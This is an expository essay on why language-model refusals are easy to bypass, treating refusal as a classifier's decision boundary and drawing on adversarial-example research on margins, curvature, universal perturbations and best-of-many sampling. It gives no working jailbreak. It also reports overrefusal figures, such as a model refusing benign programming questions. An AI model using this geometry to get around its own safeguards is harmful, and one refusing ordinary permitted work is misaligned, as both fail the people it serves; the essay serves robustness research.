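# Decision boundary geometry and why refusal behavior is easy to bypass

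## Refusal treated as a classification problem

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with violence. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. One explanation of why jailbreaks are easy to find comes from the study of classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its decision changes. The boundary's geometry describes how far ordinary inputs lie from it and how sharply it bends. If refusing and answering are two classes, a jailbreak is a harmful request that falls on the answering side of the boundary.

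Researchers first found this weakness in simpler classifiers. Biggio and colleagues in 2013, and Szegedy and colleagues independently soon after, found that a tiny deliberate change to an input could make a classifier get it wrong, even though the input's true class stayed the same. Szegedy's group called such inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history.

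### From training to a function

A language model pretrained on web text has no particular tendency to refuse requests until developers train it to. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods: fine-tuning on example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's preferences into a reward that the model is trained to maximize; and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

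*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 to decide when to refuse. Developers first gave a model each prompt together with the written safety policy and told it to consult the policy before answering. They recorded its reasoning and answers, filtered out the unsafe ones, and trained on the rest with the policy removed from the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions to refuse or comply. The model infers the line between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer from examples rather than from a written formula, much as an image classifier infers the line between cats and dogs.

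Let x be a prompt and f(x) a number that is positive when the model refuses and negative when it answers. The refusal boundary is the set of prompts where f(x) = 0. A model's output is partly random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. A natural choice for f is therefore the log-odds of refusal, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model refuses, which puts the boundary at p = 1/2. Plenty of prompts fall between consistent refusal and consistent compliance. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) drew 25 outputs for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts and, to get clean examples, discarded every prompt on which fewer than 80% of the outputs were clear refusals or clear compliance.

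Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, built a model in which f is explicit. They put a special marker in front of every refusal in the training data, so the model learned to produce it before refusing. At run time, the model assigns the marker a probability p(x), and the system emits the marker whenever p(x) exceeds a threshold T set by the operator. This makes f(x) = p(x) − T, so the operator can move the boundary without retraining by changing T.

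Other researchers approximate f for models that have no such marker. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that a small Llama model opens its reply with "I can't". About 88% of the model's refusals begin this way, but the score separates refused from answered prompts only moderately well (AUROC 0.764, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) instead has a second model read the finished response and uses the log-odds that it is a refusal, counting positive values as refusals.

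Even labelling a response as "refused" is error-prone, and the errors carry over into any measured refusal boundary. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a search for stock phrases agreed with human labels on 68% of 50 responses and caught only 36% of the refusals. A safety model used as the labeller agreed with the human labels on 86%.

### Two boundaries and two kinds of error

The refusal boundary is the line between the requests a model refuses and those it answers. The harm boundary is where that line should be under a stated policy. Training is meant to make the two boundaries coincide, but they never match exactly.

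A model can make two kinds of error where its refusal boundary differs from the harm boundary. It may answer a harmful prompt, which is called a jailbreak if someone worded the prompt to get that result. It may also refuse a harmless prompt, which is called overrefusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two errors, with harmful prompts crossing the boundary in one direction and benign prompts crossing it in the other.

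Two small models misplaced the refusal boundary in opposite directions. The Llama model in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* failed to refuse 37.3% of harmful prompts and wrongly refused 1.2% of harmless ones, so its boundary lay well inside the harmful region. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model with a built-in one-bit safety classifier that refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts in a standard test but answered only 32% of the safe ones, because words like "kill" triggered refusals even in programming questions. Forcing the bit to "safe" made the model answer 95.2% of the safe prompts and refuse only 39.0% of the unsafe ones.

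Moving the boundary reduces one type of error but increases the other. When Jain and colleagues varied T on a test of 1,000 queries that a model should decline and 379 similar-looking ones that it should answer, correct refusals and false refusals rose and fell together. Reducing both types of error at once requires changing the boundary's shape. Developers sometimes move the boundary on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a more conservative refusal boundary for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

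What counts as overrefusal depends on the policy. Anthropic defines it as refusing to respond to benign prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) considers only the requested task, so it counts refusing to translate a hateful passage as overrefusal. A developer with a stricter policy could call the same refusal correct.

The usual measure of the opposite error is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets a model to answer. It is harder to measure than an ordinary error rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the true criterion for success, which is whether an expert would say the response violates the policy, from the judge, usually another language model, that stands in for the expert. In their worked example, the attack success rate is truly 50% for two systems and the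 judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges from different model families gave very similar overrefusal figures but substantially different figures for harmful compliance.

The number of tries matters even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison that scored one attack on a single try per request and the other on the best of 392. If a model answers a harmful prompt 1% of the time, the chance of at least one answer in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. In their own test, they sent each unmodified harmful request to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

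This changes where the boundary effectively lies. The line p = 1/2 is sensible for a user who asks once. But if a user asks 50 times, the model has to refuse about 98.6% of the time on each try to keep the overall chance of an answer below one half. The same prompt can therefore be well on the refused side of the boundary for the first user and on the answered side for the second.

### Margin

The margin of an input is its distance from the refusal boundary. For a linear classifier, which scores an input by a weighted sum, the distance has an exact formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more, and the margin of x is

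|w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Suppose each prompt is represented by two numbers, with w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The prompt x = (2, 3) scores 3·2 + 4·3 − 10 = 8, so the model refuses it. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin is 8/5 = 1.6. The nearest boundary point is (1.04, 1.72), reached by moving directly opposite to w. Other directions require a longer move. Changing only the first number requires a move of 8/3, about 2.67, and moving at right angles to w never reaches the boundary. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score from 8 to 80 but leaves the boundary and the margin unchanged.

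Neural networks are not linear, and in general no formula gives the distance. A limit on how steep f can be still gives a lower bound on it. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most L per unit of change in its input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′.

The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant; smaller means smoother. Suppose that x′ has the opposite decision from x. Then f has opposite signs at the two points, so the gap |f(x) − f(x′)| is larger than |f(x)| alone. Put the two inequalities together and |f(x)| < L·‖x − x′‖, which rearranges to

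‖x − x′‖ > |f(x)| / L.

No change of length |f(x)|/L or less can flip the decision. For the linear classifier, L equals ‖w‖, so this bound equals the exact margin.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) turned this relation into an early practical method for deep networks in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. When a classifier gives each class its own score, the gap between the top two scores replaces |f(x)|, and L in the denominator is multiplied by a small constant (√2 for straight-line distance). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that the bound is tight, meaning that no better guarantee is possible from the score and L alone.

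People tend to forget the division by L. Brau and colleagues plot the scores of two image classifiers around the same photograph. The first, a standard network, gives the right class a seemingly safe lead of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, so the lead must fall at an average rate of nearly 150 per unit of distance. The second has L = 1 by construction and a guaranteed radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34. Its smaller lead lasts more than three times as far. Similarly, even if a chatbot refuses a prompt with 99.9% probability, we can't tell how robust the refusal is without knowing how fast that probability can drop as the prompt changes.

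The guarantee protects the model's decision whether or not it is correct, so if the model already answers a harmful prompt, the guarantee certifies that it will also answer nearby versions of that prompt. The guarantee also requires a finite L, which language models do not straightforwardly have. Their attention layers, which relate each token to the others, multiply the input by itself, and Brau and colleagues explain that this leaves the output's rate of change unbounded. A finite L does exist on the bounded set of vectors that real prompts occupy, but nothing in ordinary training keeps it small.

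### Three places to measure a distance

For images, "distance" usually means distance in pixel values. For prompts, it can mean at least three things, so a refusal margin means little until someone specifies which one is being used.

The most direct measure of distance to the decision boundary is the number of characters or tokens someone must insert, delete or replace before the decision flips. Brau and colleagues cite work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that adapts the Lipschitz guarantee to this distance for text classifiers, and certifies a number of edits within which the decision will not change.

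The boundary can also be drawn in the space of activations, the vectors of numbers inside the model at a given layer and token, where the linear formula often applies directly. For example, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trains a linear classifier to predict refusal from the activations at the end of a model's reasoning. Other researchers have found that moving the activations along a single direction can make refusal more or less likely.

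Finally, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses the output probabilities. At every step of the response, it compares the model's scores for tokens from a short list of refusal phrases with those for tokens from a list of compliance phrases. The gap between the two is a margin that anyone with access to the scores can calculate.

Distances in one of these spaces don't convert to distances in another at a fixed rate. If a prompt's activations lie a distance m from the boundary and a single edit can move them by at most K, then n edits move them by at most nK, and the model's decision is safe against any n smaller than m/K. But K may well exceed m, since one word can change the sense of a sentence, and then the formula doesn't guarantee safety against even one edit. Output probabilities have the same problem, as the image classifier with its lead of 10.2 showed.

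Most activations correspond to no text, because prompts are countable and the activations they produce fill almost none of a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies activation steering, in which an experimenter with access to a model's internals adds a vector to its activations to change its behaviour. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions about how the model's weights are initialised, almost surely no prompt can produce the steered activations. A small steering vector that switches off refusal therefore need not correspond to a small edit to the prompt, or to any edit.

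The theorem rules out only an exact match of internal states, so a quite different prompt may still lead the model to the same harmful answer. The experiments found large gaps between steered activations and those produced by the candidate prompts. This is some evidence that prompts don't come close to the steered states, but nobody can test every prompt.

### Where the comparison with image classifiers strains

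The standard way to attack an image classifier is to change the image in tiny steps that follow the slope of the classifier's score. Text is made of discrete units, so a prompt can't be changed in such small steps. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes automated attacks on language models inefficient, sometimes close to random search, and that human experts were still finding the strongest attacks. That last point may be going out of date quickly, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions jailbreaks found through "intensive automated red-teaming", attacks run by software against the company's own models.

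A deeper difference is that jailbreakers have no reason to stay close to the original prompt. Researchers confined image attacks to small changes because a large one can alter the right answer. If a picture of a cat is changed into a picture of a dog, "dog" becomes the correct label. Rando and colleagues point out that no such limit makes sense for jailbreaks, since the developer wants no harmful output from any input. An attacker may rewrite the request completely, wrap it in a story or spread it over a long conversation. A small margin around a harmful prompt means that a small change can bypass refusal, but a large margin is less reassuring than it would be for an image, because distant rewordings may still work.

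Unlike an image classifier, which outputs a single label, a language model generates its response token by token and can switch between refusing and complying partway through. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models at each token of a response and found that the difference was concentrated in the first few tokens. Even a base model tends to keep refusing if its response begins with a refusal. In models like these, f(x) mostly describes how the response begins. A full account would need a separate f at every token, each depending on what the model has already written.

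Finally, the prompt alone may not determine whether an answer would be harmful. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material, one worded as a dry calculation and the other with a more openly suspect purpose. The model answered the first in full and refused the second, although the answers would have been equally useful to someone with bad intentions. OpenAI responded by grading the output instead. Its newer training method, used for GPT-5, multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer scores zero and a partial, high-level answer can score well. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made responses safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones. A model trained this way often neither refuses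 nor fully complies, and in those cases the sign of f(x) no longer indicates whether the answer was harmful.

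## Why the nearest boundary is close in high dimensions

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly under heavy random noise, yet mislabel it after a deliberately chosen change too small to see. A short calculation shows how both are possible.

### Random steps and chosen steps

Take the linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b again, now with d numbers in each input, and let x have margin r, measured as straight-line distance in the input space. Walk from x along any unit vector v. A step of length t changes the score by t(w·v), so the walk reaches the boundary when t|w·v| = |f(x)|. Dividing both sides by the length of w gives

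t = r / |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between v and w. Walking straight at the boundary means |cos θ| = 1 and t = r.

If we choose the unit vector v at random and rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one, cos θ is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have the same average, so each averages 1/d. A typical |cos θ| is therefore about 1/√d, and a straight line in a typical random direction has to go about r√d to reach the boundary.

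With d = 4,096 and r = 1, the boundary is typically about 64 away in a random direction, compared with 1 in the direction straight toward it. Even if the walker tries each direction both forwards and backwards, only about a third of random directions reach the boundary within a distance of 64, about one in 700 within 20, and fewer than one in a billion within 10. If all the weights in w have the same size, the step straight toward the boundary changes each coordinate by only 1/64. This is enough to reach the boundary because all 4,096 small changes move the score the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel.

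The calculation gives the ratio between two distances, so r itself could still be large. It also shows that we can learn little about r from random testing, because a classifier whose output stays the same under random noise of length 50 may still have a margin below 1.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked what happens between these extremes. Their attacker may move only within a randomly chosen m-dimensional subspace, but picks the best direction inside it. That direction is the shadow that w casts on the subspace. By the same averaging argument, the shadow of a unit vector has a squared length of about m/d, so the attacker needs a step of about

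r√(d/m).

An attacker with very little control over the input can still reach the boundary with a much smaller step than random noise needs. In the example above, access to 41 of the 4,096 dimensions (1%) cuts the step from 64 to 10, and access to a quarter of them cuts it to 2.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image classifiers, including two trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and averaged over 1,000 images for each. The measured step was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one, even with m as small as d/100. In a separate demonstration, they let the attacker add only combinations of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which gave the attacker about 1/228 as many dimensions as the image has. The additions still changed the label and were not visible in the picture.

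### When the boundary bends

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and a step of 10r leaves plenty of room for a boundary to bend towards the walker or away. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. If the largest ball that fits at the most sharply bent point has radius R, the curvature is κ = 1/R. A flat boundary has κ = 0. They prove that the √(d/m) rule survives, up to constant factors, as long as

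κr ≤ 0.2m / (ζd),

where ζ is a constant that approaches 1 from above as m grows. For m = d/100, the tightest bend must have a radius of at least 500 margins.

They could not check this demanding condition directly because κ is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They inferred low curvature from the formula's accuracy and from two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly straight except where the boundaries of different classes meet. But a random slice can easily miss a few sharply curved directions.

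### One change that works on many inputs

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) reported such directions in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, where they tried to explain why small universal perturbations exist. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that makes a classifier mislabel most of its inputs.

A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, and any input changes sides if pushed far enough along the weight vector w or in the opposite direction. More generally, suppose that the shortest paths from many inputs to the boundary all lie in one m-dimensional subspace. Then a single vector in that subspace, with a length on the order of √m times the typical distance to the boundary, will move most of those inputs across it. Such a vector is called a universal perturbation. For a linear classifier with L classes, m = L − 1, which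 is usually much smaller than the input dimension d. In deep networks, the shortest paths spread over many more dimensions, and the flat-boundary estimate is larger than the universal perturbations found in practice.

When the boundary is curved, a sideways step, at right angles to the shortest route, can still cross it. Suppose x has margin 1 and that, in some two-dimensional slice, the region with x's label lies inside a circle of radius R that touches the nearest boundary point. A sideways step from x leaves the circle after √(2R − 1), which is about 4.4 for R = 10. If the boundary were flat, the same step would never cross it. So if the boundary curves around many inputs along the same sideways direction, one moderate step in that direction changes the label of all of them.

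To test this, they took 100 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and found the nearest boundary point to each in a small network. They averaged the curvature at those points and kept the few directions in which the boundary bent most strongly around the images. Random vectors from this small subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs. An existing search algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Different vectors from the subspace were very dissimilar, which may be why retraining on known universal perturbations had helped so little. Networks with different architectures also shared part of the subspace, so a change designed for one could work on another.

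A jailbreak that works across many requests looks like the textual counterpart of a perturbation that works across many images. If the comparison holds, harmful prompts on unrelated subjects have refusal boundaries that lie or bend the same way, and a single rewording moves them all across. The flat case is easier for refusal than for images, because a jailbreaker only needs to move prompts from refused to answered. A shift along w that gets one refused prompt answered also works on every other refused prompt with a smaller margin. Training a model on known jailbreaks one at a time might then leave many others in the same subspace still working. This is only an analogy, because the experiments added identical numbers to every image, whereas adding the same sentence to two prompts can move their activations by different amounts in different directions.

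### Are nearby errors unavoidable?

The results so far concern the shape of a particular boundary, but a more pessimistic argument holds for any shape. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces any region of non-negligible size is close to almost every point. If a classifier's errors form such a region, almost every input has an error nearby, however well the classifier was trained.

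*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies this with a toy problem. A classifier must identify which of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, a 500-dimensional input lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. A deliberate search still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

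They then proved a limit for any model on this task. If the model is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The best place to hide errors is a single round cap at one pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to its equator, so a cap covering even 1% of the area reaches almost that far. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error about 0.10 away. Doubling this distance would require cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000. The team trained 60 networks, some with 29 million parameters, and found them all close to the limit.

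A network avoids this limit if it makes no errors. A simpler network with the right built-in form, trained on unlimited data, reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to almost arbitrary data on a sphere or in a cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and draw a random point from it. With probability at least

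1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

the classifier either mislabels that point or changes its answer somewhere within distance ε. V is the peak density of the class compared with a uniform spread over the whole sphere. For n = 500, ε = 0.2 and a uniform class (V = 1), the probability is above 99.99%.

The formula's guarantee depends on V. In the same example, there is no guarantee once V exceeds about 34,000, which happens if the class occupies less than one part in 34,000 of the sphere. Natural images occupy a far smaller share of all possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static.

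Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) built their reply, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, around this point. They use the word "concentration" in a different sense, to describe data packed into a small volume. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its data in a volume that shrinks exponentially with dimension. This isn't sufficient, since two classes might be packed into the same place, but a robust classifier does exist if the packed regions are also well separated. In their example on the sphere, one class crowds around a single point, the Shafahi formula gives no useful bound, and a plain linear classifier is robust. They also point out that human vision is quite robust on natural images, so some robust classifier evidently exists, though their proof doesn't provide a way to learn one.

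Shafahi and colleagues showed that high dimension alone does not make images easy to attack. They enlarged MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This raises the dimension without making the problem harder, and they proved that the best achievable robustness scales with the size of the image. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, probably because they are more varied.

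Measurements on real images also count against the pessimistic argument. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry allowed a much larger margin than training produced. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to estimate such limits from samples, and Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, tightened it. For CIFAR-10, with each colour value free to move by about 3% of its range, they found that concentration of measure still allows more than 93% robustness, far above any classifier they knew of. The estimate ignores which labels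 belong to which images, however, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that labels are essential to the true limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Tightly packed data creates a different problem. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) note that when data occupy only a thin, low-dimensional sheet, many directions lead off it. Training determines the classifier's decisions on the sheet but hardly constrains them just beside it, so the boundary can run very close to the data without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

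### Measuring the boundary around real images

Theory does not force the boundary to be close, so how close it is in practice, and in how many directions, has to be measured. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements so far. The study used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. It tested two architectures, each in a standard version and an adversarially trained version, which was trained on inputs perturbed to cause errors.

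For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on until they had 50 directions. To see what happens between those directions, they also located the boundary along 100 random mixtures of them. The search can miss the shortest change, so the true boundary may be closer than they report.

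If the boundary between two classes were flat, the search would have found only one direction, because any step at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes and flat boundaries, it would have found at most nine. It found 50 for every image. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more slowly with each added direction, and most of the growth came in the first few. Even along the standard network's 50th direction, the change needed to cross the boundary was hard to see. Adversarial examples around these images therefore fill large connected regions, rather than the isolated points or thin spikes that some earlier theories proposed.

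The accuracy figures for the ResNet-50 architecture show how much difference training makes. Lengths are straight-line distances with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Length of change | Standard training, nearest direction | Standard training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
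| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A perturbation of length 0.25 makes the standard network misclassify most images, even along the tenth-best direction. Adversarial training moves the boundary several times farther from the images but lowers accuracy on unmodified images by about four and a half percentage points. The choice of architecture had much less effect.

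To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 of the images and ten directions for each. At a boundary point they computed the shape operator, a matrix that describes how the boundary's perpendicular tilts along the surface. Its eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, one for each independent direction along the boundary. They derived the formula from scratch and checked it on simple surfaces because earlier papers had used conflicting formulas. The older curvature figures, including those behind the work on universal perturbations, therefore deserve some caution.

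The boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images, and more curved within the ten close directions than within random ones. The lower curvature in random directions fits the 2016 finding that random slices of the boundary are nearly straight. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places. At every point, the boundary bent around the image in some directions and away from it in others, and in standard networks it bent away on average. This neither confirms nor refutes the account of universal perturbations, because that account requires the boundary to bend around images only in a few directions that many images share.

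### Flattening the landscape on purpose

Adversarial training made boundaries flatter and more distant, but the flattening could be a side effect. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested this possibility in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) by training networks to be flat without showing them any adversarial examples.

They worked with the loss, the number that training minimizes, which rises as the classifier gets an input more wrong. Let c be the rise in loss needed to flip the label, g the steepness of the loss at x, and ν its largest curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic near x, the distance to an error is at least

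(g/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g = c = 1, this distance is 1 when the loss has no curvature, 0.5 when ν = 4 and 0.25 when ν = 24. A curved loss can reach the threshold at a much shorter distance from the same starting slope, because the slope keeps increasing.

Their method, CURE, adds a penalty whenever the slope of the loss changes between a training image and a nearby point in a highly curved direction. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Under attack, a standard ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.0%, compared with 36.3% with CURE and 43.7% with adversarial training. For a larger network, the figures were 0.0%, 41.4% and 45.8%. Flattening alone thus produced most of the benefit of adversarial training, which is good evidence that flattening is a cause of robustness in image classifiers. However, CURE reduced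 the smaller network's accuracy on unmodified images from 94.9% to 81.2%.

CURE flattens the loss rather than the boundary, although a flatter loss usually comes with a flatter boundary. Its penalty also provides no guarantee. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates a provable upper limit on a network's curvature, layer by layer. Developers can penalize this limit in training and use it to certify a safe distance around an input.

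### From pixels to tokens

These experiments all used images or artificial points. A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, a vector that often has several thousand coordinates. Some of the experimental results apply better than others to these embeddings.

The √d and √(d/m) rules carry over best because they are facts about vectors and require only a nearly flat boundary. They apply directly to anyone who can adjust embeddings or activations freely. Someone who can only type text has to jump from one token's embedding to another's. If the jumps available at one position pointed in 100,000 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the best would have a cosine of about 4.4/64 with the ideal direction. It would have to be about 15 margins long to cross the boundary, compared with 64 for a typical jump, so a large vocabulary partly makes up for the lack of fine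 control. But real embeddings aren't random, and the true figure could be better or worse for the attacker.

Curvature also has a clear meaning in embedding space, where researchers can measure and flatten the slopes of the loss. Flattening the loss there protects against small movements, but swapping a word is a larger one. The distances that Paiton and colleagues measured describe particular image networks, so they don't transfer to language models, but the method could. With only two classes, refusing and answering, a flat refusal boundary would yield a single close direction, so finding dozens would show that the boundary bends or comes in several pieces.

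The concentration theorems apply least well to language models. Token embeddings form a finite set of points, so the peak density V is infinite and the sphere formula gives no useful bound. Shafahi and colleagues suggest avoiding infinite densities by adding a little noise to the data, but a noisy embedding no longer corresponds to any token.

Their theorem about changing only a few coordinates puts no limit on how many token edits a refusal could survive, even though its underlying inequality also holds for strings of independently chosen symbols. The theorem says that changing k of n symbols is enough to produce an error with probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n), where U is the peak density of the class compared with random strings. For completely random strings, about 2.3√n changes suffice 99% of the time, or 23 symbols in 100. For real prompts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the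 formula guarantees something only if roughly 37,000 different tokens could plausibly appear at each position, and ordinary sentences are far less varied than that.

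## Whether simpler boundaries are more robust

Researchers disagree about whether simpler boundaries are more robust. Flattening the loss made image classifiers more robust, which suggests that simpler boundaries help. But in much of the theory, adversarial examples arise because boundaries are too simple. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "simple" in three senses.

### Three meanings of "simple"

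A simple boundary may be smooth, meaning it has low curvature or the classifier's score has a small Lipschitz constant. It may depend on only a few input features. Or it may come from a low-capacity model, which can represent only a narrow range of boundaries, often because it has few parameters.

A small example shows how these meanings differ. Suppose a classifier uses two features of each prompt and must refuse (0.1, 0) while answering (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1). The vertical line through zero separates them correctly. It is flat, uses only the first feature and requires only a linear classifier, but it is just 0.1 away from each prompt. No straight line that separates them can stay farther from all three, because the refused prompt is only 0.2 away from the segment joining the other two.

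A new boundary drawn halfway between the refused prompt and each answered one has two straight pieces that meet at a corner, far off at (−2.5, 0). This boundary needs both features and a model that can represent a corner, but it stays 0.51 away from every prompt, about five times as far as the previous one.

A flat boundary can belong to a steeper function than a bent one, as measured by the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the score is +1 at the refused prompt and −1 at the others. A score that depends only on the first feature has to fall by 2 within a distance of 0.2, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 10. For the bent boundary, we can use the distance to the boundary, negative on the answered side, divided by 0.51. That score has a Lipschitz constant of about 2.

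### How training settles on one feature

In problems much like this one, neural networks learn the straight boundary. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency, known as simplicity bias, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They treated a feature as simpler if a boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to classify the data perfectly.

One of their datasets had 50 features, each of which predicted the class perfectly. A single cut separated the classes on the first feature. On each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the class. Shuffling the first feature reduced the network to guessing. Shuffling all 49 others left its performance unchanged and its output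 scores almost the same. The network could learn the banded features, since it reached 100% accuracy on them once the simple feature was removed.

Relying on only the simplest feature makes a classifier much less robust. A classifier that averages over all d features has a margin of order √d, because an attacker has to change a large share of them, while the margin of one that uses only the simplest feature does not grow with d. Shah and colleagues searched for universal perturbations against three kinds of network and found nearly the same one each time, with more than 99% of it concentrated on the simple feature.

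They also stacked pictures so that one class showed a handwritten 0 above a car and the other showed a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the vehicle pictures. Adversarial training widened the margin somewhat on the artificial datasets, but the networks still did not use the complex features.

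The accompanying theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The data have one linear feature, one three-band feature and many pure noise features. Training starts from small random weights, adjusts only the first layer and uses at least on the order of d² examples. After a few steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded feature. The banded feature has the same average in both classes, which helps explain why its weights barely change.

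These datasets are artificial, and the number of cuts is rarely known for real features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of a feature and established the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

### When a robust boundary needs a richer model

Shah's networks could represent a robust boundary, but training did not produce one. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed problems in which no simple classifier is both accurate and robust, however it is trained.

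In the first problem, each input has n coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and each coordinate matches the class with probability 0.51. A linear classifier can add up the coordinates. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum averages 2,000 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 316, so it almost never has the wrong sign. But an attacker who can shift every coordinate by 0.03 can move the sum by 3,000. Weighting the coordinates differently doesn't help. If the weights' absolute values add up to W, the average score in the right direction is at most 0.02W, while shifting every coordinate by ε moves the score by εW. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1 and loses no accuracy, but it is no longer linear.

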